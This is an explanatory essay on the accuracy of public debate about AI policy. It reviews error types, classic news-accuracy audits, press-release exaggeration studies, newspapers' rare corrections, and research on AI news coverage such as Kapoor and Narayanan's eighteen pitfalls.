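# How accurate is public discourse on AI policy, and does accuracy matter?

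## What does it mean for a debate about AI policy to be accurate?

In *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google hoped to build in Chile could need over a thousand times as much water as the whole population of the town around it. Hao (2025) later corrected the figure, which was about a thousand times too high. A data centre is a building full of computer servers, and AI companies need many of them. Questions of AI policy include where companies may build data centres, which tests a developer must run before it releases a system, what it must disclose, and who pays when something goes wrong. Here, "safeguard" means any measure that aims to limit harm from AI, from safety tests and disclosure duties to limits on data centre construction.

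People who argue about AI safeguards in newspapers, on podcasts and in legislatures rely on factual claims, such as how much water and electricity data centres use and what the law already requires. How often are those claims wrong, and do the errors change which laws people want? The second question is harder than it looks, because a resident who learns that the Chilean figure was wrong may still oppose the data centre for other reasons, such as noise, power lines or a dislike of Google.

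Journalists supply much of the material, but executives, politicians and campaign advertisers contribute too. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, collects its verdicts on their claims on its *Artificial intelligence* page. In the summer of 2026 it gave a rating of Mostly False to a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 38,000 ChatGPT queries take as much water as growing one California almond. Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, received a Half True for saying that a state bill ensured data centres would not raise utility rates. An Ohio campaign advertisement about tax breaks for data centres was rated Mostly True.

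Investors and protesters take part too. Richards (2026) recounts in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* how Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers of protests against it were proxies for the Chinese government, and later said he had no evidence. Researchers produce many of the numbers that others repeat. Ordinary people pass the numbers on, answer polls, vote and occasionally catch mistakes. A reader, Andy Masley, prompted Hao's correction.

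PolitiFact's scorecard, where 75 of 83 verdicts are False or the harsher Pants on Fire, is not a reliable measure of how accurate the debate is. The scorecard also includes fakes that people make with AI, which have nothing to do with policy, and fact-checkers tend to pick claims that already look doubtful.

### Five ways a claim can fail

In a hypothetical case, a company tests its chatbot on a thousand medical questions and publicly reports that it got forty wrong, or 4%. A debate that cites this figure can be inaccurate in five ways.

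- **False.** The company's own advertisement puts the error rate at 0.4%.
- **Exaggerated.** A campaigner announces that the chatbot injures one patient in twenty-five. The test involved no patients.
- **Out of date.** Two years later a legislator quotes the 4% at a hearing, although the company has since replaced the model with one that gets 1% wrong.
- **True, but missing the comparison a reader needs.** A newspaper reports the 4% and leaves out that doctors who sat the same test got 5% wrong.
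- **True, but placed so that it misleads.** A website prints the 4% directly beneath the story of a patient who died after a wrong prescription. The patient had never used the chatbot.

The advertisement contains a factual error, which is a statement that a record, measurement or document shows to be false. The legislator's remark does too, if the legislator offers the 4% as the current rate. An exaggeration is a claim stronger than the one in the source it reports, and anyone who has the source can usually catch it. The newspaper and the website make subjective errors, because their emphasis, omissions or framing misleads even though each sentence may be true.

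The errors also differ in direction. The campaigner raised a false alarm, a public claim that overstates a danger, and the advertisement offered false reassurance, which understates one. If the doctors had got only 1% wrong, the newspaper's omission would have helped the company instead of hurting it.

*新聞媒體如何建構科學真實* (Chang, 2013), a project report on how Taiwanese media cover research, draws the line between objective and subjective errors slightly differently. Chang sorted inaccuracies into errors, omissions and misinterpretations, and counted omissions as objective because a coder can compare a news article with the original study and see that the article lacks the date or the sample. This works when the missing item is in the study. But the comparison a reader needs may be in another study, or nobody may have measured it, and then someone has to judge which comparison would be fair, so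 a missing comparison belongs with the subjective errors. Chang left the rating of misinterpretations to the scientists whose research the articles described. They know the work best, but Chang admits that they may already have a low opinion of the press. An accuracy audit, which samples published items and counts errors by a fixed procedure, is therefore more reliable for factual errors than for subjective ones.

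Subjective errors are not minor, however. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment conversation recalled meeting people who objected to ChatGPT because a query used ten times as much energy as a Google search. Even if that multiple is right, ten Google searches use very little energy, and people aren't criticized for running a thousand of them.

A well-documented case of misleading placement outside AI comes from a study of vaccine headlines on Facebook by Jennifer Allen and colleagues. According to MIT Sloan, the most influential vaccine-sceptical headline was a Chicago Tribune report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and that federal health officials were investigating. Nothing in the headline was false, but it left readers to infer that the vaccine caused the death.

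*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "paltering" for deliberately creating a false impression with true statements. An editor in a hurry can create the same impression by accident, so whether a text is accurate and whether its author is honest are separate questions.

### Forecasts and values

Many disputes about AI are not about accuracy, even when the people in them talk as if they were. In September 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026). A hoax is a fabricated fact. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is a forecast, and no record yet exists that could settle it. People can believe or reject that forecast for bad reasons, or with far too much confidence, without making a factual error. Eight days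 later, Trump told the United Nations that the people now giving such warnings were the same ones who had warned of climate change and promoted what he called the Russia and Ukraine hoaxes. PolitiFact could rate that claim False because who said what, and when, is a matter of record.

A forecast can still contain a factual error. Hao's book cited an estimate, from researchers at the University of California, Riverside, of how much water AI might need by 2027. The book used the wrong word for the kind of water use the researchers had estimated, which is a mistake whether or not the estimate proves right. A newspaper that quotes only the top of a range, or drops the "might", also exaggerates the forecast regardless of what happens later. Unlike forecasts, claims about what AI systems can do now can be settled by a test, though a claim that was right eighteen months ago may well be out of date.

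Some disagreements about AI policy come from differing values, and correcting the facts won't resolve them. In September 2026, protesters at Oregon's capitol demanded a three-year halt to new data centres. Two people could agree on every figure for water, jobs and tax revenue and still disagree about the halt because one of them cares more about the river.

Much of the debate about AI policy can't be fact-checked because people are trying to predict what will happen before there is strong evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk making useless rules if they act on a new technology before strong evidence arrives, but risk serious harm if they wait.

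### Amounts, rates and other terms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI model, the program that turns a request into an answer. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as one multiplication. Bengio and colleagues also use "compute" for the chips, software and buildings, so a sentence about a country's "access to compute" is probably about hardware.

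FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures its speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens the two to a stock and a flow. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, because "petaFLOPS" in *AI Sovereignty* means a speed of a quadrillion operations per second, while "FLOPs" in *Beyond Training* (2026) is the plural of FLOP. A cluster of chips that sustains 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second performs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

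Some laws set a compute threshold for that total, an amount of training compute above which the developer has legal duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Training builds a model from data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a commission that advises the US Congress on China wrote for legislators and the public, conveys the difference but contrasts "trained models" with "inference models", as though there were two kinds. It is one model at two stages. (The glossary has no entry for compute or FLOP, though it uses the word "compute" repeatedly.)

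Both thresholds count the compute used in training but not in inference. Yet a developer can make up for less training by letting the model compute for longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* estimates that a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in one design might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in another. So a columnist who writes that EU law caps the compute a chatbot may use is wrong on two points, because the threshold triggers duties without limiting compute, and it excludes the compute used to answer users.

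The same confusion arises with electricity, but with the names reversed. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which energy is used, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the amount. A 10-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 50 watt-hours. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts (100 million watts) continuously uses 876 gigawatt-hours in a year, and one that averages half that draw uses half the energy. "The site uses 100 megawatts a year" is therefore meaningless. Comparing a site's megawatts with a town's megawatt-hours is worse, because it looks like a valid comparison.

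Water withdrawal is everything a facility takes from a source, and consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. A plant that takes 100 litres from a river and puts 80 back has withdrawn 100 and consumed 20. Hao's book used the Riverside estimate to say that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Hao has since changed the verb to "use", explaining that the correct term is use or withdrawal. The original wording overstated how much water would be lost, since consumption is only part of withdrawal.

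The remaining two terms, "uninformed" and "misinformed", describe people. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) call people uninformed if they hold no belief on a factual matter and misinformed if they confidently hold a false one. In *Understanding health knowledge failures*, Schulz and Nakamoto (2025) make the same distinction for medical knowledge and argue that the two groups respond differently to information.

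The distinction between uninformed and misinformed people matters most when pollsters add up opinions. Uninformed people guess, and their guesses presumably cancel out, whereas misinformed people may share the same wrong belief and so pull the total in one direction. But guesses cancel out only if people are as likely to guess too low as too high, and when the true figure is close to zero, like the energy used for a single chatbot answer, there is far more room to guess too high. Pollsters also have to ask how sure people are, to tell guesses from beliefs.

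### From an error to a policy

An error matters in practice only if somebody publishes it, people come to believe it, the belief changes which safeguards they want, and their demand changes policy. Each step is a separate empirical question, and evidence that one happens does not show that the next does.

Publication is the easiest stage to establish, but the size of the audience also matters. Hao's book passed this stage easily, and the WIRED story that Undark (2025) republished called it a "blockbuster". Most errors have fewer readers. Allen told MIT Sloan that content must be both persuasive and widely seen to change behaviour at scale. The vaccine headlines in Allen's study drew 2.7 billion views on Facebook. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation accounted for 0.3% of those views, or about 8 million. The Tribune headline alone drew more than six times as many.

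According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, factual but misleading posts reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as the flagged falsehoods did. The study's researchers estimated this from survey experiments and audience figures, and did not count missed vaccinations. An accuracy audit that counts every article once can miss such differences in effect.

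People do not automatically believe the claims they hear. O'Leary made his accusation about Chinese proxies on Fox News, but a viewer in Utah who knew the protesters could have dismissed it.

The link from belief to preference is the hardest to test, because preferences can also shape beliefs. Kuklinski and colleagues argue that people fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever fits the attitudes they already hold. Someone may believe the worst figure for data centres' water use because they already dislike data centres. A survey that finds the belief and the dislike together doesn't show which came first. Researchers can learn more from an information treatment, in which they show a fact to a randomly chosen part of the sample and compare its answers with everyone else's.

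Public demand may influence governments. Kuklinski and colleagues note that American politicians in the 1990s sometimes changed course in debates over matters such as trade and welfare, "apparently" in response to polls. The caution is warranted because politicians have other reasons to change their minds.

A false claim loses influence at each step between reaching the public and changing policy, and these losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the claim reaches 10% of voters, convinces a fifth of them, and changes the policy preference of a tenth of those it convinces. It has then changed the preferences of 0.2% of voters. That is too few to matter in most controversies, although a smaller shift can decide a close one, and many outlets repeating the same error would raise the figure. Legislators who believe a wrong number can also act on it in a committee vote without any public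 pressure.

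## How often does news about science and technology contain errors?

Audits have found errors in 10% to 61% of news stories. Most of this variation comes from differences in how researchers counted.

To check the accuracy of a news story, some researchers ask the people who appear in it to mark its mistakes, while others compare it with a document, such as the scientific paper it reports. The surveys mostly cover local reporting, and the comparisons mostly cover medicine, genetics and climate change, so applying the results to technology news requires judgement.

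### Asking the people in the story

Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota ran the pioneering survey of newspaper accuracy in 1936. Charnley mailed 1,000 items from three Minneapolis newspapers to people named in them and asked them to point out mistakes. The replies covered 591 items, and 46% contained at least one error.

Later researchers used the same method. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, took 200 articles from each of five regional newspapers in each country. They included only articles signed by a reporter, excluded wire copy and picked one main source per article, never the same person twice. Each source received the article and a six-page questionnaire with checkboxes for factual errors, such as a misspelt name, a wrong date or a misquotation, and for subjective errors, such as missing information or a sensational tone.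 The sources also rated the seriousness of each error from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The error rate is the share of returned articles in which the source marked at least one error.

In a study published in 2005, Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people used as sources by 14 American newspapers, and 3,287 answered. They marked at least one factual error in 48% of the stories, at least one subjective error in 46.5%, and at least one error of either kind in 61%, so about a third of the stories must have been marked for both. Swiss sources marked factual errors in 60% of stories. Italian sources did so in 52%, but only 154 of the 1,000 Italians replied, and Porlezza and colleagues treat that figure as exploratory.

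Between Charnley's study and Maier's, American researchers reported error rates from 41% to 60%, according to a table from Maier's paper that Jonathan Stray reproduces on a personal website. Stray concludes that the rate has held about steady for seven decades, while Porlezza and Russ-Mohl write in a book chapter that it has been rising. Stray's conclusion is better supported, because researchers began to separate factual from subjective errors only in the 1960s. Maier's 61% therefore probably includes complaints that Charnley's sources weren't asked about, and Maier's 48% for factual errors is a closer match to Charnley's 46%.

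Most of the errors behind the 48% rate are small. American sources gave their factual errors an average severity of 2.8 out of 7, and Swiss sources gave theirs 2.5. The most common errors included headlines that sources considered wrong and quotations they did not recognise. Swiss sources were most bothered by mistakes in their own names (3.6), which are unlikely to change readers' views. Wrong numbers matter more to a policy debate, and sources marked those in about 13% of the American stories and 12% of the Swiss ones. They said essential information was missing from 28% and 35%, respectively. American sources called 18% of stories sensationalised and 11% understated, while Swiss sources called 21% sensationalised and 5% understated.

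People in the news can judge whether a story has their names, job titles and quotations right, but they are less reliable on the rest of it. A hydrologist quoted in a story about a data centre can tell whether the reporter described the aquifer correctly, but probably not whether the tax figures are correct. Sources also have interests to protect, so a company's spokesman may call a fair account of a chemical leak sensationalised. When Tillinghast put sources' complaints to reporters in a 1982 study, the reporters often insisted that their stories were accurate, and Tillinghast concluded that much of what sources saw as error was a difference of opinion. William Blankenburg found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally. Sources also tend to blame reporters more than themselves. When Porlezza and colleagues asked what had caused the errors, sources blamed the reporter's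 poor understanding for about one flawed story in four, and misinformation from a source for fewer than one in fifty.

People who have found a mistake may be more likely to reply to the questionnaire. The American factual error rate of 48% would fall to 33% if every story sent to someone who didn't reply was free of factual errors, and rise to 65% if every one contained an error. In Switzerland, where only half replied, the same calculation gives a range from 30% to 80%. These assumptions are extreme, but they show that non-response could account for the gap between the two countries, and Porlezza and colleagues decline to conclude that Swiss newspapers are worse than American ones.

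Independent checkers get similar results, though, so most of the errors that sources report are probably real. In 2009 Irish researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found mistakes in 29. They also surveyed sources, and only 3.4% of those who responded rated the errors they found as serious or very serious.

### Comparing the story with the research

Kocher and Shaw suggested in 1979 that auditors should stop relying on sources' opinions and instead compare each story with an official record chosen in advance. Porlezza and colleagues object that most of what newspapers print has no such record. News about research usually has one, because reporters are describing a published paper.

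The auditor collects stories that report a study, finds the study and writes a codebook, a set of rules for what counts as a discrepancy. Coders compare each story with its study and record the discrepancies. A second coder independently repeats some or all of the work to check that two people applying the same rules reach the same answer.

In *Reporting on Risk*, Singer and Endreny (1994) compared news stories about hazards with the published research reports they cited. The stories came from 15 American newspapers, magazines and television programmes, monitored for four months in 1984. Two-fifths of the stories contained at least one statement that differed substantially from the report. NBC News, for example, told viewers that researchers had studied 133 men who had massive heart attacks while exercising, but only nine of the men had been exercising at the time. Singer and Endreny could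 not find one report because the journalist had given the wrong reference. Their standard was lenient. If they had required stories to mention how likely the hazard was and whether the alternatives were safer, they would have had to call most of the coverage inaccurate. According to the abstract of *A Question of Accuracy*, Singer's 1990 article on the same problem, most media reports introduce some error of omission, emphasis or fact. That proportion is higher than two-fifths because it includes omissions and shifts of emphasis.

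In 2004, Tania Bubela and Timothy Caulfield of the University of Alberta found much less serious problems when they compared 627 newspaper articles from Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia with the 111 genetics papers the articles reported. According to Progress Educational Trust's summary, *No evidence of media genohype*, 63% of the articles contained no exaggerated claims, 26% contained slightly exaggerated claims and 11% contained moderately to highly exaggerated claims. But 85% of the articles covered only the benefits of the research. Bubela and Caulfield saw a tendency to play up benefits and play down risks in the scientific papers too, and they suspected that scientists were subtly hyping their own work.

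Climate researchers have compared news with the agreed view of a whole field instead of with single papers. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, sampled a random 2% of the articles that mentioned global warming or climate change in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019. Two coders read each of the 4,856 articles and decided what it conveyed about the cause of the warming. Of the 2,662 that conveyed something about the cause, 90% reflected the scientific consensus that humans are the main cause.

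The 90% figure does not apply to all 4,856 articles, and "accurate" has a narrow meaning here. The coders judged only how articles treated the causes of warming, so an article that doubled the expected rise in sea level would have passed as long as it blamed the rise on people. They also passed a New York Times item in which Senator Barbara Boxer promised a bill to limit emissions, because it took the consensus for granted, although it explained no science. Of the 265 articles that failed, 263 understated the human role by presenting natural variation as an equal or larger cause, and two overstated it. These newspapers therefore gave false reassurance about the cause of warming far more often than false alarm, but McAllister and colleagues did not test for false alarm about its consequences.

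In Canada, 71% of the relevant articles in the National Post reflected the consensus, against 97% in the Toronto Star. By year, the share ranged from 82% in 2010 to 96% in 2015. McAllister and colleagues also point out that researchers still cite a 2004 study of American newspapers as evidence of a continuing problem, with 808 citations since 2016. That study found that a habit of quoting both sides had distorted climate coverage, but it only covered the period up to 2002, so the criticism may be out of date.

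Audits that compare news stories with the papers they cover miss errors in the papers themselves. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet and colleagues, 2017) found that newspapers covered 13% of the studies that first reported a link between some factor and a disease, but only 2% of the later studies that tested such links again. Excluding research on lifestyle, the figures were 13% and 1%. A reporter can summarise a first study accurately and still leave readers with a belief that later research overturns, so these audits probably understate how much science news is false.

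### Why the rates differ so much

| Audit | What counted as an error | Who judged | Share of stories with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier, 14 US newspapers | Any factual or subjective error | A person in the story | 61% |
| Porlezza and colleagues, Switzerland | Any factual error | A person in the story | 60% |
| Maier, 14 US newspapers | Any factual error | A person in the story | 48% |
| Singer and Endreny, hazard research | A statement substantially different from the research report | Coders | About 40% |
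| Bubela and Caulfield, genetics | Moderate or high exaggeration | Coders | 11% |
| McAllister and colleagues, climate | A wrong account of what causes the warming | Coders | 10% |

Part of the difference comes from whether an audit counts claims or stories. Suppose a story has ten checkable claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. All ten are right with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so about 40% of such stories contain at least one error. An audit of these stories would find errors in about 5% of claims but 40% of stories. At the same accuracy per claim, 14% of stories with three claims and 64% of stories with twenty claims would contain an error. If ten claims per story is a fair guess, Maier's 48% would correspond to claims that are right about 94% of the time.

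McAllister and colleagues asked one question about each article, so their 10% is closer to an error rate per claim than to the rates from the surveys, where one wrong digit was enough for a story to count as inaccurate.

Errors also cluster in the same stories rather than occurring independently. Maier's sources marked an average of 1.36 errors per story. If those errors had been spread at random, about 26% of the stories would have had none, but 39% had none. Errors presumably cluster because a reporter who has misunderstood the subject will get several things wrong at once. A newspaper can therefore make many errors and still publish many stories without any.

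Definitions matter at least as much. Bubela and Caulfield's exaggeration rate for the same 627 articles is 11% if slight exaggeration is ignored and 37% if it is included. *Pharmacogenetics and the print media* used the higher rate. This analysis of 96 British newspaper articles about how genes affect people's response to medicines found exaggerated claims in 29% of them, and described this as consistent with Bubela and Caulfield, who had found that "a third" of articles exaggerated. A headline calling genetics coverage accurate could also be a fair account of Bubela and Caulfield's study. If a reader thinks that an article about a new treatment ought to mention its risks, the failure rate is 85%.

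Who judges accuracy also matters. Someone who appears in a story can tell when the reporter has misrepresented a conversation, which a coder comparing the story with the scientific paper would miss. But the coder has no reputation at stake and applies the same rule to every story. For policy debate, where the danger is a wrong number or an inflated finding rather than a misspelt name, the coders' results are more useful, provided the codebook covers those errors.

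### Exaggeration in press releases

The sources in Maier's surveys rarely blamed errors on misinformation from a source. Research on the press releases that universities and journals send to reporters about new studies gives reason to doubt the sources' account.

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected all 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 related news stories. They coded three kinds of claim: advice to readers, causal language about correlational research (which observes that two things go together without experimenting on either), and conclusions about humans from work on animals, cells or simulations.

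The coders rated causal claims on a seven-step scale. A statement that wine drinking "is associated with" cancer ranks low on the scale, one that it "might increase" the risk ranks higher, and one that it "increases" the risk ranks at the top. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher than anything in the paper. Coding one paper with its release and stories took three to four hours.

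Among the press releases in which each kind of claim could arise, 40% exaggerated the advice, 33% exaggerated a causal claim and 36% exaggerated what the work meant for humans. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the stories about it did so too, compared with 18% when the release did not, so the exaggeration was about four and a half times as common in news that followed an exaggerated release. Sumner and colleagues report this difference as an odds ratio of 20, which is larger because it compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

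The study's counts imply that about 70% to 86% of the exaggerated stories, depending on the kind of claim, followed an exaggerated press release. In the rest, the exaggeration came from the journalists or another source.

The same group then coded 534 press releases from leading journals, including the Lancet, Nature and Science, and 582 news stories, all from 2011 (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*). Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the original study in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, using 348 releases that the same 20 universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded everything.

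| Releases | Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, if the release did | News that exaggerated, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| | Cause | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
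| | Cause | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| | Animals to humans | 21% | 72% | 9% |

For causal claims, the three sets of results are almost the same. For advice, the link disappeared in the replication, and Bratton and colleagues think the definition of exaggerated advice is at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer adds a sensible warning not to eat too much, the coders must record exaggerated advice because the paper contained none. The advice figures are therefore best set aside. The fall in animal claims from 36% to 21% is probably real, since most of the universities had in the meantime signed an agreement to be open about animal research, which commits them to mention the animals in their press releases.

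All these studies are observational, and a vivid paper could lead a press officer and a journalist to the same overstatement independently. Still, reporters are known to rely heavily on press releases, and in Germany Breiden found in 2002 that most factual errors in news agency reports were already in the releases. For a more direct test, Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran an experiment with 312 health-related press releases from nine press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). They made the headline and main claim of some releases match the strength of the evidence, added an explicit statement about cause to others, did both to a third group and left the rest unchanged as a control. Bratton and colleagues count the trial among the partial replications that produced a similar pattern.

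Sumner and colleagues found little sign that modest press releases get less news coverage. In 2011, 57% of university releases with an overstated causal claim got some coverage, compared with 50% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across university and journal releases together, those with caveats got as much coverage as those without, and the caveats often survived into the news. A Dutch team, Schat and colleagues, found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Even if the Dutch result is right, journalists seem quite willing to cover accurately described research.

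The 2014 paper came out in December and drew wide attention among press officers. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared university press releases from January to June 2014 with those from the same months of 2015, after removing references to the year so that the coders could not tell which were which. The share that overstated a causal claim fell from 28% to 13%.

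The comparison covers only 98 releases, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 16% to 45% for 2014 and from 6% to 25% for 2015. A similar count for 2011 gave 19%, so 2014 may have been a bad year. Bratton and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that other people were scrutinising health news at the time. They are careful not to make a causal claim, but someone who saw only their paper's title could think they had made one. In the news stories, overstatement fell from 30% to 20%, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

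The 2011 figure also depends on how exaggeration is defined. On the original seven-step scale, 33% of that year's university releases overstated a causal claim. Adams and other members of the group later found that readers don't reliably distinguish "is associated with" from "linked to" or "might". When they stopped counting switches between those phrases as exaggeration, the figure for the same collection fell to 19%. The 19% figure is the better guide to what readers are likely to believe.

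Bratton and colleagues also found that about 40% of 168 scientific papers based on correlational evidence contained a causal claim. A journalist who repeated such a claim would not be exaggerating relative to the paper.

Audits like these are slow. Sumner and colleagues estimate that coding the journal releases took about 700 full days of work, which helps explain why auditors check only a few hundred stories at a time, for a few kinds of claim. Language models can now do much of the reading, but someone still has to decide what counts as an error and compare a sample of the model's decisions with those of careful human coders, because a model that misreads "linked to" will misread it in every story.

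### How rarely newspapers correct errors

Correcting an error soon reduces the harm it does, but newspapers seldom do so. Maier followed up 1,220 stories from ten American dailies in which sources had identified factual errors, and found published corrections for 23, just under 2%. Slate reported that the stories contained 2,615 errors in total, and that no newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles.

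Maier writes in Nieman Reports that only about one in ten sources who found errors told the newspaper. Many thought the mistake too trivial, some thought a correction would do little good, and some feared the newspaper would retaliate. Sources said they had reported errors in 130 of the stories, but the newspapers published only four corrections. Yet surveys of American editors and reporters indicate that most believe a correction always follows a detected error.

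These figures need some discounting because Maier took the sources' word for what was an error, and some editors may have looked into a complaint and decided that the story was right. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a wrong job title or age, and few readers would care that they went uncorrected. But the procedure gives no reason to think that important errors were corrected much more often, and later writers can find and repeat a wrong figure that stays in a newspaper's archive. Karen Hao's correction of the Chilean water figure was unusual because a reader checked the figure and Hao acted on it.

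The number of corrections a news organisation publishes is a poor measure of its accuracy. By Maier's count, the New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine in 2004. Slate credits the increase to the newspaper's invitations to complain by email and on a free telephone line. When the American broadcaster National Public Radio adopted a vigorous policy of finding and correcting mistakes, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years.

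## How accurate is news coverage of AI?

Nobody knows how accurate news coverage of AI is, because no published study appears to have sampled news stories about AI and counted their factual errors. Researchers have done this for local news, health, genetics and climate change. Those who study AI coverage have mostly recorded what the stories are about, how optimistic they sound and whom they quote.

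Experts have conflicting impressions of news coverage of AI. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen mentions a professor of AI who gave media reporting on the subject about two out of ten, and technologists who complain in private about relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, concludes from the research that coverage is mostly uncritical and led by industry.

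### Topics, tone and sources

Part of the evidence for that conclusion dates from 2018. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles on AI that six British outlets published over eight months focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff. That was nearly twice the share for academics and six times the share for government. (Nielsen describes the same 33% as a share of the sources, not of the articles. These are different quantities, and an auditor would have to go back to the original factsheet to see which one the researchers measured.)

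Reporters' reliance on industry sources is a reason to suspect that AI coverage is exaggerated, since exaggerated press releases lead to exaggerated health news. But it doesn't show how much coverage is exaggerated. A reporter who quotes a chief executive word for word makes no factual error, even if the executive is wrong.

Tone is no better a guide to accuracy. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* classed 78 of 90 newspaper articles about AI in health care as positive, but a positive article about a scanner that works may be entirely accurate.

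*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to name the moral of each story in a large collection published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories about AI leaned towards caution, and the models rated 33% of them negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But the models rated 41% of the North American outlets' other articles negative, so these outlets' AI coverage was less negative than the rest of their news.

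Of the 12,924 articles Piper and Pearman collected, 8,924 were about AI. They chose the other 4,000 as a comparison group because those articles were not mainly about AI. Their abstract describes all 12,924 as articles about AI, so a journalist who copied that figure would make a factual error in good faith.

Other recent studies also don't check whether news coverage of AI is accurate. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* covers topics and emotions in 1,466 news items. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from news in 27 countries, and recorded them as the articles described them. In *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, Dijkstra, de Jong and Boscolo (2024) did assess quality, through a close reading of 40 European articles.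 But their coders judged rigour by whether an article contained references, links or sources, so an article with a wrong number could pass if it included a link.

The closest thing to an error count covers news reports that chatbots drove people to psychosis or suicide. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) collected 71 news articles about 36 cases and classified each article by the evidence it offered and how strongly it blamed the chatbot. The most common causal wording was "alleged", used in 33 of the 61 articles with complete data, although the researchers had expected many articles to claim more about causes than the evidence supported. The evidence was usually thin, with 34 of the 61 articles relying mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical records.

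Chung and colleagues did not check whether the events happened as described, so their figures don't measure how many of the articles were wrong. Accuracy matters here because 85% of the articles included calls for regulation.

### Eighteen recurring faults

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, analysed over 50 articles on AI from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat and compiled the recurring faults, according to their blog post *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) illustrates each fault with an example.

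Four of the 18 faults involve false comparisons between AI and people, such as a picture of a humanoid robot above a story about software that finds patterns in financial data. Six involve inflated or incorrect claims. Two come from treating companies as neutral sources and reusing their publicity. The last six hide limitations. For example, Bloomberg reported that an algorithm predicted crime with 90% accuracy but, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, gave readers no way to work out what that meant.

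Their main example is a 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, a product that marks school work, in which they found 19 problems. The article described the software as something that "teaches itself how to score", although the software only compared pupils' answers with correct answers that someone had entered. The article also cited research as showing that machine learning raises student performance, but the linked study doesn't mention machine learning. These are factual errors, but most of the other problems, such as hyperbole or leaving the caveats to the end, are subjective.

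Readers cannot calculate an error rate from this list because Kapoor and Narayanan do not report how many of the articles had each fault, how many had none, or how they picked the articles. If they picked ones that looked bad, every article could be flawed even if most AI coverage was fine.

The checklist also mainly covers one kind of mistake, overselling what AI can do. A false claim that AI cannot do something would match none of its 18 faults. One of its examples is a 2021 New York Times prediction that chatbots, then clumsy, would "eventually become truly conversational", which it lists as an unjustified claim about future progress. ChatGPT came out two months after the checklist. Kapoor and Narayanan could still fairly object that the Times had offered no evidence, but a coder who marked the prediction as an error would have been wrong.

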